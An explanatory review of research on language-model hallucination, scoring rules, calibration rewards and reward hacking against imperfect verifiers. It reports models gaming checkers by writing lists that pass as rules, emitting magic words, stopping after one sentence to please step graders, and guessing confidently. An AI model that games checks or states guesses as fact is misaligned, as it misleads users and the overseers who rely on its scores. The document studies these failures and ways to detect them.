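On the resource-rational view, a model should write more before answering only when the benefit justifies the extra computation. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) looked for this behaviour in models whose training, they say, did not explicitly penalise computation.

In the puzzle, a table lists the values of up to 16 binary variables and an output for each of several trials. Two of the variables determine the output through a known logical function, and the model must find which two. It can check one pair at a time against every trial, or go through the trials one at a time and eliminate the pairs that don't fit. Elimination requires keeping track of many pairs at once.

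Two DeepSeek models and two Qwen3-Next models mostly checked pairs when the puzzles had few variables, and moved towards elimination as the number of variables grew. Their reasoning also got longer on larger puzzles, and it improved accuracy. DeepSeek R1's accuracy stayed almost perfect throughout, while DeepSeek V3's soon fell towards chance or zero when it had to answer without reasoning.

The exception was exclusive or (XOR), where the output is 1 if exactly one of the two variables is 1. The Qwen models almost never used elimination on it. Hu and colleagues explain that XOR trials rule out fewer pairs, so elimination isn't worth the effort. But if the variables are 1 about half the time, XOR trials rule out more pairs on average than AND trials. Suppose eight of the 16 variables are 1 on some trial. There are 120 possible pairs. With AND, an output of 1 leaves 28 pairs, but an output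 of 0 leaves 92 and is about three times as common. With XOR, an output of 1 leaves 64 pairs and an output of 0 leaves 56. A better explanation may be that the remaining pairs are harder to keep track of with XOR. After an AND trial with an output of 1, the model can cross out every variable that was 0, whereas an XOR trial leaves a scattered set of pairs to remember. Avoiding elimination for this reason would still be a sensible response to limited resources.

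It is less clear whether the models were taking effort into account. The number of variables and trials explained only a modest part of their choice of strategy. They may have switched to elimination on large puzzles because people's written solutions to such puzzles tend to use it. Hu and colleagues also allow that long reasoning may reflect attention's limited ability to hold intermediate results, rather than a decision about effort. To show that the behaviour is resource-rational, researchers would have to make the models use each strategy at each puzzle size and check that the one they normally choose gives the best accuracy for the tokens it uses. Hägele and colleagues found that models' longer attempts at a question were about as accurate as their shorter ones, which suggests that models don't always pass such a test.

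## Right-or-wrong scoring and confident guessing

When a language model doesn't know the answer to a question, it can guess or say that it doesn't know. Models often guess and state the guess as fact. If the guess is plausible but false, researchers call it a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

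Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that pretraining produces hallucinations even when the training text contains no falsehoods, and that right-or-wrong scoring then rewards models for guessing. A revised version of their paper appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

### Why error-free text still leads to errors

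Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model can get them right in sentences it has never seen. A person's birthday follows no such pattern, so a model that has never read it has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it.

To turn this into a theorem, Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution, and are all valid, while the other half are random errors. Any language model can take this test if one labels a statement "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

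err ≥ 2 · err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_test is its error rate on the test, and |V| is the number of valid statements, which is small compared with |E| for facts like birthdays. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the training text lands above the threshold and how often the model's output does. Pretraining should make δ small, because if the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would lower the loss.

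The next step is to estimate how many facts the model has missed, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The chance that the next item from a source is new is roughly the share of items seen exactly once so far. Suppose the training data contain 100 million answers to birthday questions, and 20% of them concern people who come up only once. Then about 20% of further answers from the same source would concern people the model has never read about.

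The training data don't indicate which date is right for those people, so the true dates can be treated as if they were drawn at random after training. This is the main trick of the proof in the *Nature* paper's supplement. The model can do no better than a coin toss on this part of the test, so it gets half of the 20% wrong, and doubling that gives an error rate of 20%. With all the correction terms included, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 18% minus δ, with 99% probability.

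The number of facts that appear only once in the training data sets a minimum for the model's error rate, because it indicates how many facts the model never saw. The model may well have memorised the facts it did see.

The floor applies to models that imitate their training text well. If writers almost always state a date when the subject comes up, a model that matches them will too, even for someone it has no information about. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors but would predict text very badly. A finished assistant can therefore avoid hallucinating by abstaining, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out.

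The theorem also leaves some hallucinations unexplained. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real publications usually appear many times in training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, these errors would come from limited capacity rather than missing data.

### Why guessing scores better

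Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests reward guessing instead. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. The policy with the highest expected score never abstains, whatever the model's beliefs. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that a model can gain points by guessing on a multiple-choice test even if it knows nothing, whereas on open questions it needs some information better than noise.

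Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined score answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" could score below a helpful answer containing factual errors.

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show what an accuracy score can hide:

| OpenAI model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
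|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

The model o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Deducting just 0.09 points for each error would reverse the ranking.

This explains why a developer who picks models by accuracy would favour the guesser, but not how much such choices have shaped any particular model. Scoring shapes the model more directly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check of the answer determines the reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, training itself favours guessing.

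### Is the guesser irrational?

Guessing is rational if the goal is a high score. The philosopher Paul Grice offered a different standard in 1975. One of his rules of cooperative conversation is that people should not say things for which they lack adequate evidence. An invented birthday breaks this rule even if it raises the score. Kalai and colleagues similarly compare models with a reliable human assistant, who would admit not knowing or ask for more context.

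In an exam, everyone knows that an answer may be a guess, so guessing misleads nobody. But someone who asks an assistant for a birthday will assume the assistant has grounds for a date it gives without a caveat. A policy that guesses in both settings does the best thing in the exam, but in the conversation it breaks Grice's rule against saying things without adequate evidence.

Right-or-wrong scoring explains guessing better than it explains confident wording. If a grader accepts "probably 3 March" as readily as "3 March", both answers get the same score, so training on that score doesn't favour dropping "probably". Confident wording raises the score only when graders mark hedged answers down, which Kalai and colleagues say happens in right-or-wrong tests. If graders don't do this, confident wording needs another explanation, such as imitation of writers who mostly knew what they were writing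 about.

### Stating a penalty for errors

Deducting points for wrong answers is an old remedy, familiar from exams such as earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence above which a model should answer. If its answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 (the preprint prints 2, which is a slip), and the expected scores are:

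| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

"I don't know" scores 0 in both columns. Giving 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentives.

The newer part of the proposal is to state the scoring rule in the question, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric, and to do this in the main benchmarks instead of in separate hallucination tests. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

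For the *Nature* paper, they tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method collects two independent answers from a model and asks the same model whether they agree. If they do, it returns the first answer, and otherwise it returns "I don't know". The researchers ran four models from 2025 on all the SimpleQA questions, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. Each cell gives the average score without the method and then with it:

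| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

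In the first column, the method lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who judges by accuracy would reject it. When the scoring rule is stated, the method raises every score. However, the improvement under a stated penalty of zero is partly a result of the design, because in that case the researchers used a different version of the method, which picks the better of the two answers and never abstains.

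A penalty also favours the method when the prompt does not state the rule, as the second column shows. Stating the rule mainly changed how the models behaved without the method. Grok 4's score under a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 46% of questions correctly when the prompt told it to guess, compared with 37% when the prompt gave no rule.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by never answering. They generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. The researchers did not train any model on the new scores, so the experiment does not measure how much hallucination would fall if developers adopted them.

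### Rewarding honest confidence

A penalty only teaches a model whether its confidence is above or below one threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence q as a number between 0 and 1, and give it the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR.

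If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p · [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) · q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p, so the model gets its highest expected score, p², by stating its actual chance of being right. Since p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If it has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.36, while stating 90% gives 0.27.

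The Brier reward is closely related to the error penalty, because RLCR trains a model on all the penalty's thresholds at once. Multiplying the penalty rule's scores by 1 − t gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If a model with confidence q faces every threshold from 0 to 1 and answers whenever t is below q, its scores sum to q − q²/2 when the answer is right and −q²/2 when it is wrong. Doubling these gives 2q − q² and −q², which are the RLCR rewards for right and wrong answers.

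The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest reporting earns the best expected score. The logarithmic score is proper too, but it fails in this role. It replaces the squared penalty with −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, so an honest answer earns on average

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

For p = 0.3, this comes to 0.3 − 0.36 − 0.25, or about −0.31. A model earns 0 if it gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and reports zero confidence in it. A deliberately wrong answer therefore scores higher on average than the model's best answer whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

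A larger reward for correctness reduces the problem. If a right answer earns 10 points instead of 1, nonsense has a higher expected score only when the best answer has less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right. But the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so no finite reward removes the problem for every p.

Damani and colleagues confirmed this on a toy task. The model was given up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. When trained with the logarithmic score, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, and its accuracy fell to 0. When trained with the Brier score, its accuracy reached 34.4%. On real questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not fail this way and was only slightly worse than the one trained with the Brier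 score.

### Accuracy and calibration after training

The main experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The researchers trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them, so that the model would often face real uncertainty. Calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten bands of confidence:

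| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other tests: accuracy | Six other tests: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training on maths problems gave a similar result. Accuracy on maths tests was nearly the same with RLCR (72.7%) as with the right-or-wrong reward (72.9%), but calibration error was lower with RLCR (0.10 compared with 0.26).

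The base model had a larger calibration error on HotpotQA than the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, so the reward did not create the overconfidence there. Training with this reward made the model more accurate but left nearly all its stated confidence levels above 90%. On the six other tests, it made calibration worse and hardly changed accuracy.

RLCR also prompts the model to analyse its uncertainty, which could explain part of the gain. When Damani and colleagues gave the same prompt to the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 without the analysis. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the reward, which is good evidence that this overconfidence persisted because the old reward did not penalise it.

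Later studies found the method less dependable. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths and got 59.5% accuracy with the right-or-wrong reward but 52.1% with RLCR. The proof that honest confidence does not reduce accuracy concerns the best policy for the reward, which training may not find. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports lightly tuned runs of a similar method on Qwen3-14B in which average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs the model produces, and a model that almost always states about 0.9 rarely produces anything lower. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that RLCR models remained overconfident overall and almost never stated very low confidence.

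In Lee and Lee's own method, the model also states its confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is right, the reward penalises a gap between this number and the model's confidence in its answer. When the answer is wrong, it penalises confidence in the reasoning. For the Llama model, this brought accuracy back up to 56.7% and cut calibration error on unfamiliar tests from 0.28 to 0.19. But with the extra penalties, a model no longer maximises its expected reward by stating its true confidence. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating 40%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from lowering the stated confidence of overconfident models, which would hurt a model that was already calibrated.

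*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to give several answers at once, each with its own confidence. On a medical test where several diagnoses could fit, a set of three answers contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by an ordinary RLCR model. But the first answer was right less often, 43% of the time instead of 55%. A doctor who wants a list of possibilities to check may accept that trade, but someone who reads only the first answer would not.

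### Objections to penalties and open rubrics

A threshold is useful only if the model can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that stated confidence does not reliably separate correct answers from hallucinated ones, and that in one DeepSeek setting average confidence was almost the same for both. The RLCR results show that training can improve this ability, but a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large.

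Models may also ignore the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the wording and not to the stakes. Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct.

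Defenders can reply that nobody had trained these models to follow thresholds, and that the larger models in the *Nature* experiment did respond. Earlier attempts at such training had failed, but He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to how GRPO, a popular training algorithm, scales rewards. GRPO samples several responses to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose one of four responses is right and the other three are wrong. With a penalty of 1 the rewards are 1, −1, −1 and −1, and with a penalty of 9 they are 1, −9, −9 and −9. After the division, both sets become 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, so the size of the penalty makes no difference.

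He, He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties to keep training stable. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. A single model can learn to adjust to the stakes, although 81% is still below the 90% target.

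Models may also abstain too much. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" could significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But Damani and colleagues warn that a model which learns to abstain on hard questions may stop attempting them and so never learn to solve them. This is a reason to introduce such rewards after a model has learned the task, or to ask it to answer every question and state its confidence.

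People also rarely tell an assistant how sure it should be before answering. Kalai and colleagues accept this and suggest that tests without a stated rule could measure whether models judge how serious an error would be without being told. For example, an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues also concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A biography may contain forty true statements and one false one, and "sometime in autumn" might be a useful answer to a question about a birthday.

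## Reinforcement learning with imperfect answer checkers

A better scoring rule helps only if the program that applies it can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, this program, called the verifier, compares the model's final answer with an answer key or runs the model's code on a set of tests. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer (a false positive), the model receives the same reward as it would for a right one.

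False positives are common. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audited widely used maths verifiers and found one that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such errors. One of those studies sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real software bugs. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

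### A rule and a list

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a verifier with a flaw that is easy to see. The model reads descriptions of some trains, learns which go east and which go west, and must state a logical rule that explains the difference. The paper's smallest example has two trains:

- train0 has a red car and goes east
- train1 has a blue car and goes west

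A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier applies this rule to both trains and accepts it because it gives the right directions. But the verifier also accepts "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", which contains no rule.

Helff and colleagues distinguish the two answers with a method they call isomorphic perturbation testing. They rename the trains and cars, change nothing else, and check the same answer again. Suppose train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2. Since t1 has a red car and t2 doesn't, the rule still gives the right directions. The list fails because it mentions train0, which no longer exists, instead of t1. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one. The test needs only the model's original answer, so it works on commercial models whose weights and reasoning are secret.

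The test detects only answers that depend on names. An answer that described each eastbound train separately by its colours and lengths would still pass after the renaming, although it might be little better than a list.

### Which models wrote lists

The researchers gave each model 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty. Models trained without verifiable rewards, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral 3 family, produced no shortcuts. The others produced 40 in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini produced 0, 32 and 84 as its reasoning effort rose from low to medium to high. (Some of these totals differ by one from those in the paper's detailed results, which the table below uses.)

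| Model | Shortcuts, easier levels | Shortcuts, harder levels | Harder tasks solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 | 64% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 1 | 82 | 59% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 | 37% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 17% |
| GPT-5-nano | 37 | 331 | 8% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 10 | 7% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 7% |

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with verifiable rewards. Their comparison is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the totals, because GPT-5-nano alone produced 368 of the roughly 500 shortcuts. Two OLMo-3 models that were also trained with verifiable rewards produced none. OpenAI does not publish its training methods, so Helff and colleagues had to assume how the GPT models were trained. The comparison between OLMo-3 and OLMo-3.1 is more informative, because the newer model was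 trained in the same way for longer and started to produce shortcuts.

The paper also suggests that models may use extra reasoning to exploit the verifier. GPT-5-mini wrote more lists at high effort, but it also found real rules for 59% of the harder tasks, up from 17%, so most of the benefit of the extra reasoning was genuine.

Harder tasks increase the incentive to write a list instead of a rule, because the rule is harder to find. According to *ReaComp* (2026), a rule in these tasks has up to four conditions. With 50 possible conditions, there are about 250,000 different rules, while a list needs only one line per train. The rules can still be found, since *ReaComp* reports that conventional search programs kept solving the hardest levels, where language models mostly failed.

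Some lists were worded as rules. In one answer, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has any one of several specific cars, which it had taken from the eastbound trains. Helff and colleagues think this may be a sign that training encourages models to hide their shortcuts. But the prompt asked for a rule, so GPT-5 may only have put its list in the requested form.

### Changing only the verifier

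The paper's strongest evidence comes from an experiment that trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train tasks, each for about 500 steps. One copy was rewarded by the original verifier and the other by the verifier that renames the trains, with a maximum reward of 10.

The first copy's scores under the two verifiers rose together until about step 250. After that, its score under the original verifier kept rising while its score under the renaming verifier levelled off, and the two ended about 3.5 points apart. The second copy's two scores stayed nearly equal throughout.

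Unlike a comparison of finished models, this experiment supports a causal claim. GPT-5-nano and GPT-4o differ in size, training data and much else, any of which could explain why only one of them writes lists. The two OLMo copies started with the same weights and trained on the same tasks with the same settings, so only the verifier or chance could have made them behave differently. Helff and colleagues ran each version once, which leaves some room for chance, but the gap was large and in the expected direction.

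Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points and a model finds the right rule for a hard task 10% of the time. Under the original verifier, trying to find the rule earns 1 point on average, while writing a list earns 10. Under the renaming verifier, the list earns nothing. One would therefore expect a model trained with the original verifier to write lists. That is the best policy for the reward it was given, and the fault lies in what that reward measures.

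The experiment covers one model and one family of logic puzzles, so similar flaws in other verifiers may have weaker effects. The prompt asked for the underlying pattern in the trains' attributes, which a list doesn't give, so a model that writes a list has ignored part of its instructions. The results don't show whether such a model "knew" that it was cheating, and the models arguably met the test as written. Researchers in inductive logic programming, the field that the puzzles come from, usually count an answer as correct if it covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, as a list does.

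### Errors that training can exploit

Some verifier errors do little harm. Suppose that a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, purely at random. A right answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. In general, if a is the chance of accepting a wrong answer and b the chance of rejecting a right one, the difference is

J = 1 − a − b

which here is 0.7. As long as J is positive, right answers still earn more, so random errors mostly slow learning down. Gupta and Joshi describe a Qwen model that reached 72% on a maths test even though its trainers had reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. A Llama model, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed.

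A model can exploit a verifier's error when the error depends on what the model writes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added different flaws to the verifier. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write a program and make up the program's output. It ended with 0.6% of its answers right, by Gupta and Joshi's account, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier.

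When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model could still do the sums correctly while using the word, but once every answer earned full reward, better arithmetic earned nothing extra. Rejecting correct answers did less damage. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums.

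The verifier's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. When the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, accuracy levelled off early. Restricting it to answers on one side of the right one reduced its initial errors but led to worse results. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided verifier teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate.

Real flaws in a checker can also be harmless. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), some programming tests accepted wrong programs, which raised the training reward without affecting accuracy on new problems. The list of trains is more dangerous because it is easy to write and works on every task.

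### Rewarding steps instead of answers

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. A process reward scores each step of the reasoning, so in principle it can penalise a model that reaches the right answer in the wrong way.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained one model on whether its final answers to primary-school maths problems were right, and another to imitate people's worked solutions. The models got almost the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But among solutions with the right answer, 19.8% of the first model's contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. These last two figures are rough, because the raters often disagreed. Counting only errors that both raters found would lower the first from 19.8% to 7.9%, and counting every error that either found would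 raise it to 31.7%.

In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly calculated 6 masks a day and 12 in two days, but in between it wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". An outcome reward does not discourage nonsensical statements like this because it depends only on the final answer.

The researchers also trained a grader to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time but with its own training labels only 77% of the time, perhaps because recognising a bad step was easier than working out the answer. Training against this grader instead of the final answers cut the share of right answers whose solutions contained a wrong step from 12.4% to 5.5%.

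Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps and trained a grader on them. The grader scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is right. Ten steps that are each 98% likely to be right score 82%, but if one of them is only 30% likely to be right, the score drops to 25%. Choosing the highest-scoring of many attempts gave correct answers to 78.2% of a set of competition problems. On recent exams that could not have been in the training data, this method got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% using a grader trained on whether final answers were correct.

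However, Lightman and colleagues used the grader only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a grader, because it keeps pushing the model towards solutions the grader overrates.

### How models exploit step graders

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that the usual way of adding up step rewards can teach a model to think without solving anything. In the usual method, each step gets credit for its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Here is an invented solution that starts well and then goes wrong:

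| Step | Score | Credit by adding | Credit by worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Announces a method | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Makes an error | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Gives a wrong answer | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Assigning credit by adding up the scores makes the first two steps more likely and the attempt to solve the problem less likely. Cheng and colleagues instead give the worst step's score to that step and every step before it. Their models did about as well as models trained on final answers, with 30% as many training steps. Training collapsed when they added up the scores.

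Scoring by the worst step has a loophole too, because a solution that never gets past its opening has no bad steps. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small model on competition problems with such a grader. Within 100 training steps, the model earned the maximum reward and got no answers right. It had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. The researchers had earlier failed to inflate this grader's scores by inserting specially chosen tokens, but resisting that attack did not make the grader safe to train against.

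With another grader, the model's average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while its accuracy never exceeded 4%. To measure how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. This lowered the average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The score before training was 0.246, so 43% of the gain came from the wording. Because accuracy stayed so low, the rest of the gain isn't evidence of better reasoning either. The problems were very hard for a model of this size, so it had few chances to earn the reward by solving them correctly.

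*ScalePRM* (2025) reports other tricks. One model failed to solve the problem it was given, then added a different problem that was already solved. When the average step score counted towards the reward, models wrote more steps. For example, adding eight trivial steps that score 1 to two doubtful steps that score 0.5 raises the average from 0.5 to 0.9.

Combining step scores with answer checks helps. The best model in Cheng and colleagues' experiments was trained with step rewards supplemented with 10% verifiable rewards. *VeriGate* (2026) uses a step grader only when every attempt at a problem has failed the answer check. Gupta and Joshi report that when the grader supplied the whole reward, exploitation cut one small model's accuracy on primary-school problems from 71% to 31%, and that using the grader only after failed checks avoided this exploitation.

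There is also less reason to prefer step rewards than many researchers assumed. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from steps by at most a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps. That factor could still be large in practice. The theorem is about earning a high reward, so it does not guarantee that the steps will be sound.

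### What each remedy requires

A designer might hope to find a verifier's errors by studying the training records. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that this cannot work, even if the records include every answer, probability and gradient. In the two-train example, the records would show that the rule and the list both earned full reward, and they would look the same if the designer had been happy with lists. Every remedy therefore needs some knowledge from outside:

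| Remedy | What the designer must know beforehand |
|---|---|
| Rename the objects in the task | Which changes should make no difference to a good answer |
| Correct the rewards for random errors | How often the verifier makes each kind of error |
| Test the verifier before training | How to produce wrong answers and recognise them reliably |
| Use a trusted verifier now and then | The right answers to at least some of the tasks |
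| Reward steps | Which steps are right in a large number of solutions |
| Reward solutions that meet a marking scheme | What a sound solution to each problem must contain |

Renaming requires the least knowledge, because one fact about trains applies to every task. But it doesn't transfer to a maths problem whose answer is just a number. Correcting for error rates works only if the errors are close to random. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the correction failed even with the true error rates, because the wrong entries in the answer key matched the model's own mistakes. Calibration rewards don't solve this problem, since they also use the verifier's output as the ground truth.

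*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes testing a verifier on many generated answers before training and comparing its verdicts with those of a stricter one. If the stricter verifier is practical to run throughout training, a designer could train with it instead. Otherwise, occasional use may be enough. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using the correct verifier on one step in ten mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off early. The runs that had collapsed needed it on every second step, and even then the models usually kept using the magic word alongside correct reasoning.

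*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that step labels take a lot of work to produce, because someone has to judge every step instead of one answer. Marking schemes require even more knowledge of each problem. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking scheme for each problem, then trained a smaller model to grade solutions against it from 0 to 10. They wanted to stop models from reaching right answers by bad reasoning, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64. The "miracle steps" in the title are sudden jumps to the right answer with no valid derivation, possibly because the model remembers the answer.

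Training on these grades instead of final answers cut the number of miracle steps from 175 to 50. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem from one competition, the model found at least one sound solution for 62.6% of the problems, up from 26.7%. The number of errors that didn't affect the final answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. Gemini also judged which solutions were sound, though its verdicts agreed well with those of human experts.

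The researchers dropped every problem on which Gemini's answer disagreed with the answer key. Their method therefore depends on a model that can already solve the problems, which makes it better suited to teaching a small model than to training the strongest one available.

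## Detecting answers reached by a shortcut

A developer who cannot repair a verifier before training can still look for shortcuts in the trained model's answers. Someone who uses another company's model cannot control how it is trained, so they can only check its answers.

### Taking the shortcut away

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, count an answer as reached by a shortcut if it passes while a hint or loophole is present and fails once they remove it. They test for a hint in the prompt by deleting it and asking again, and for a loophole in the verifier by marking the same answer with a corrected verifier, much as Helff and colleagues did by renaming the trains.

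This definition misses hints that a model uses but doesn't need. Suppose a prompt asks for 7 × 8 and mentions that the answer is 56. The model may copy the 56 without multiplying. If the hint is removed, the model multiplies and gets 56 again, so the definition counts the copied answer as honest. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test that replaces the right hint with a wrong one. A model that copies will then give the wrong answer.

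The definition can also attribute a success to a hint that had no effect. If a model ignores hints and solves a problem half the time, half of its successes with the hint will be followed by a failure without it. Repeating both runs many times would show that the model succeeds equally often with and without the hint.

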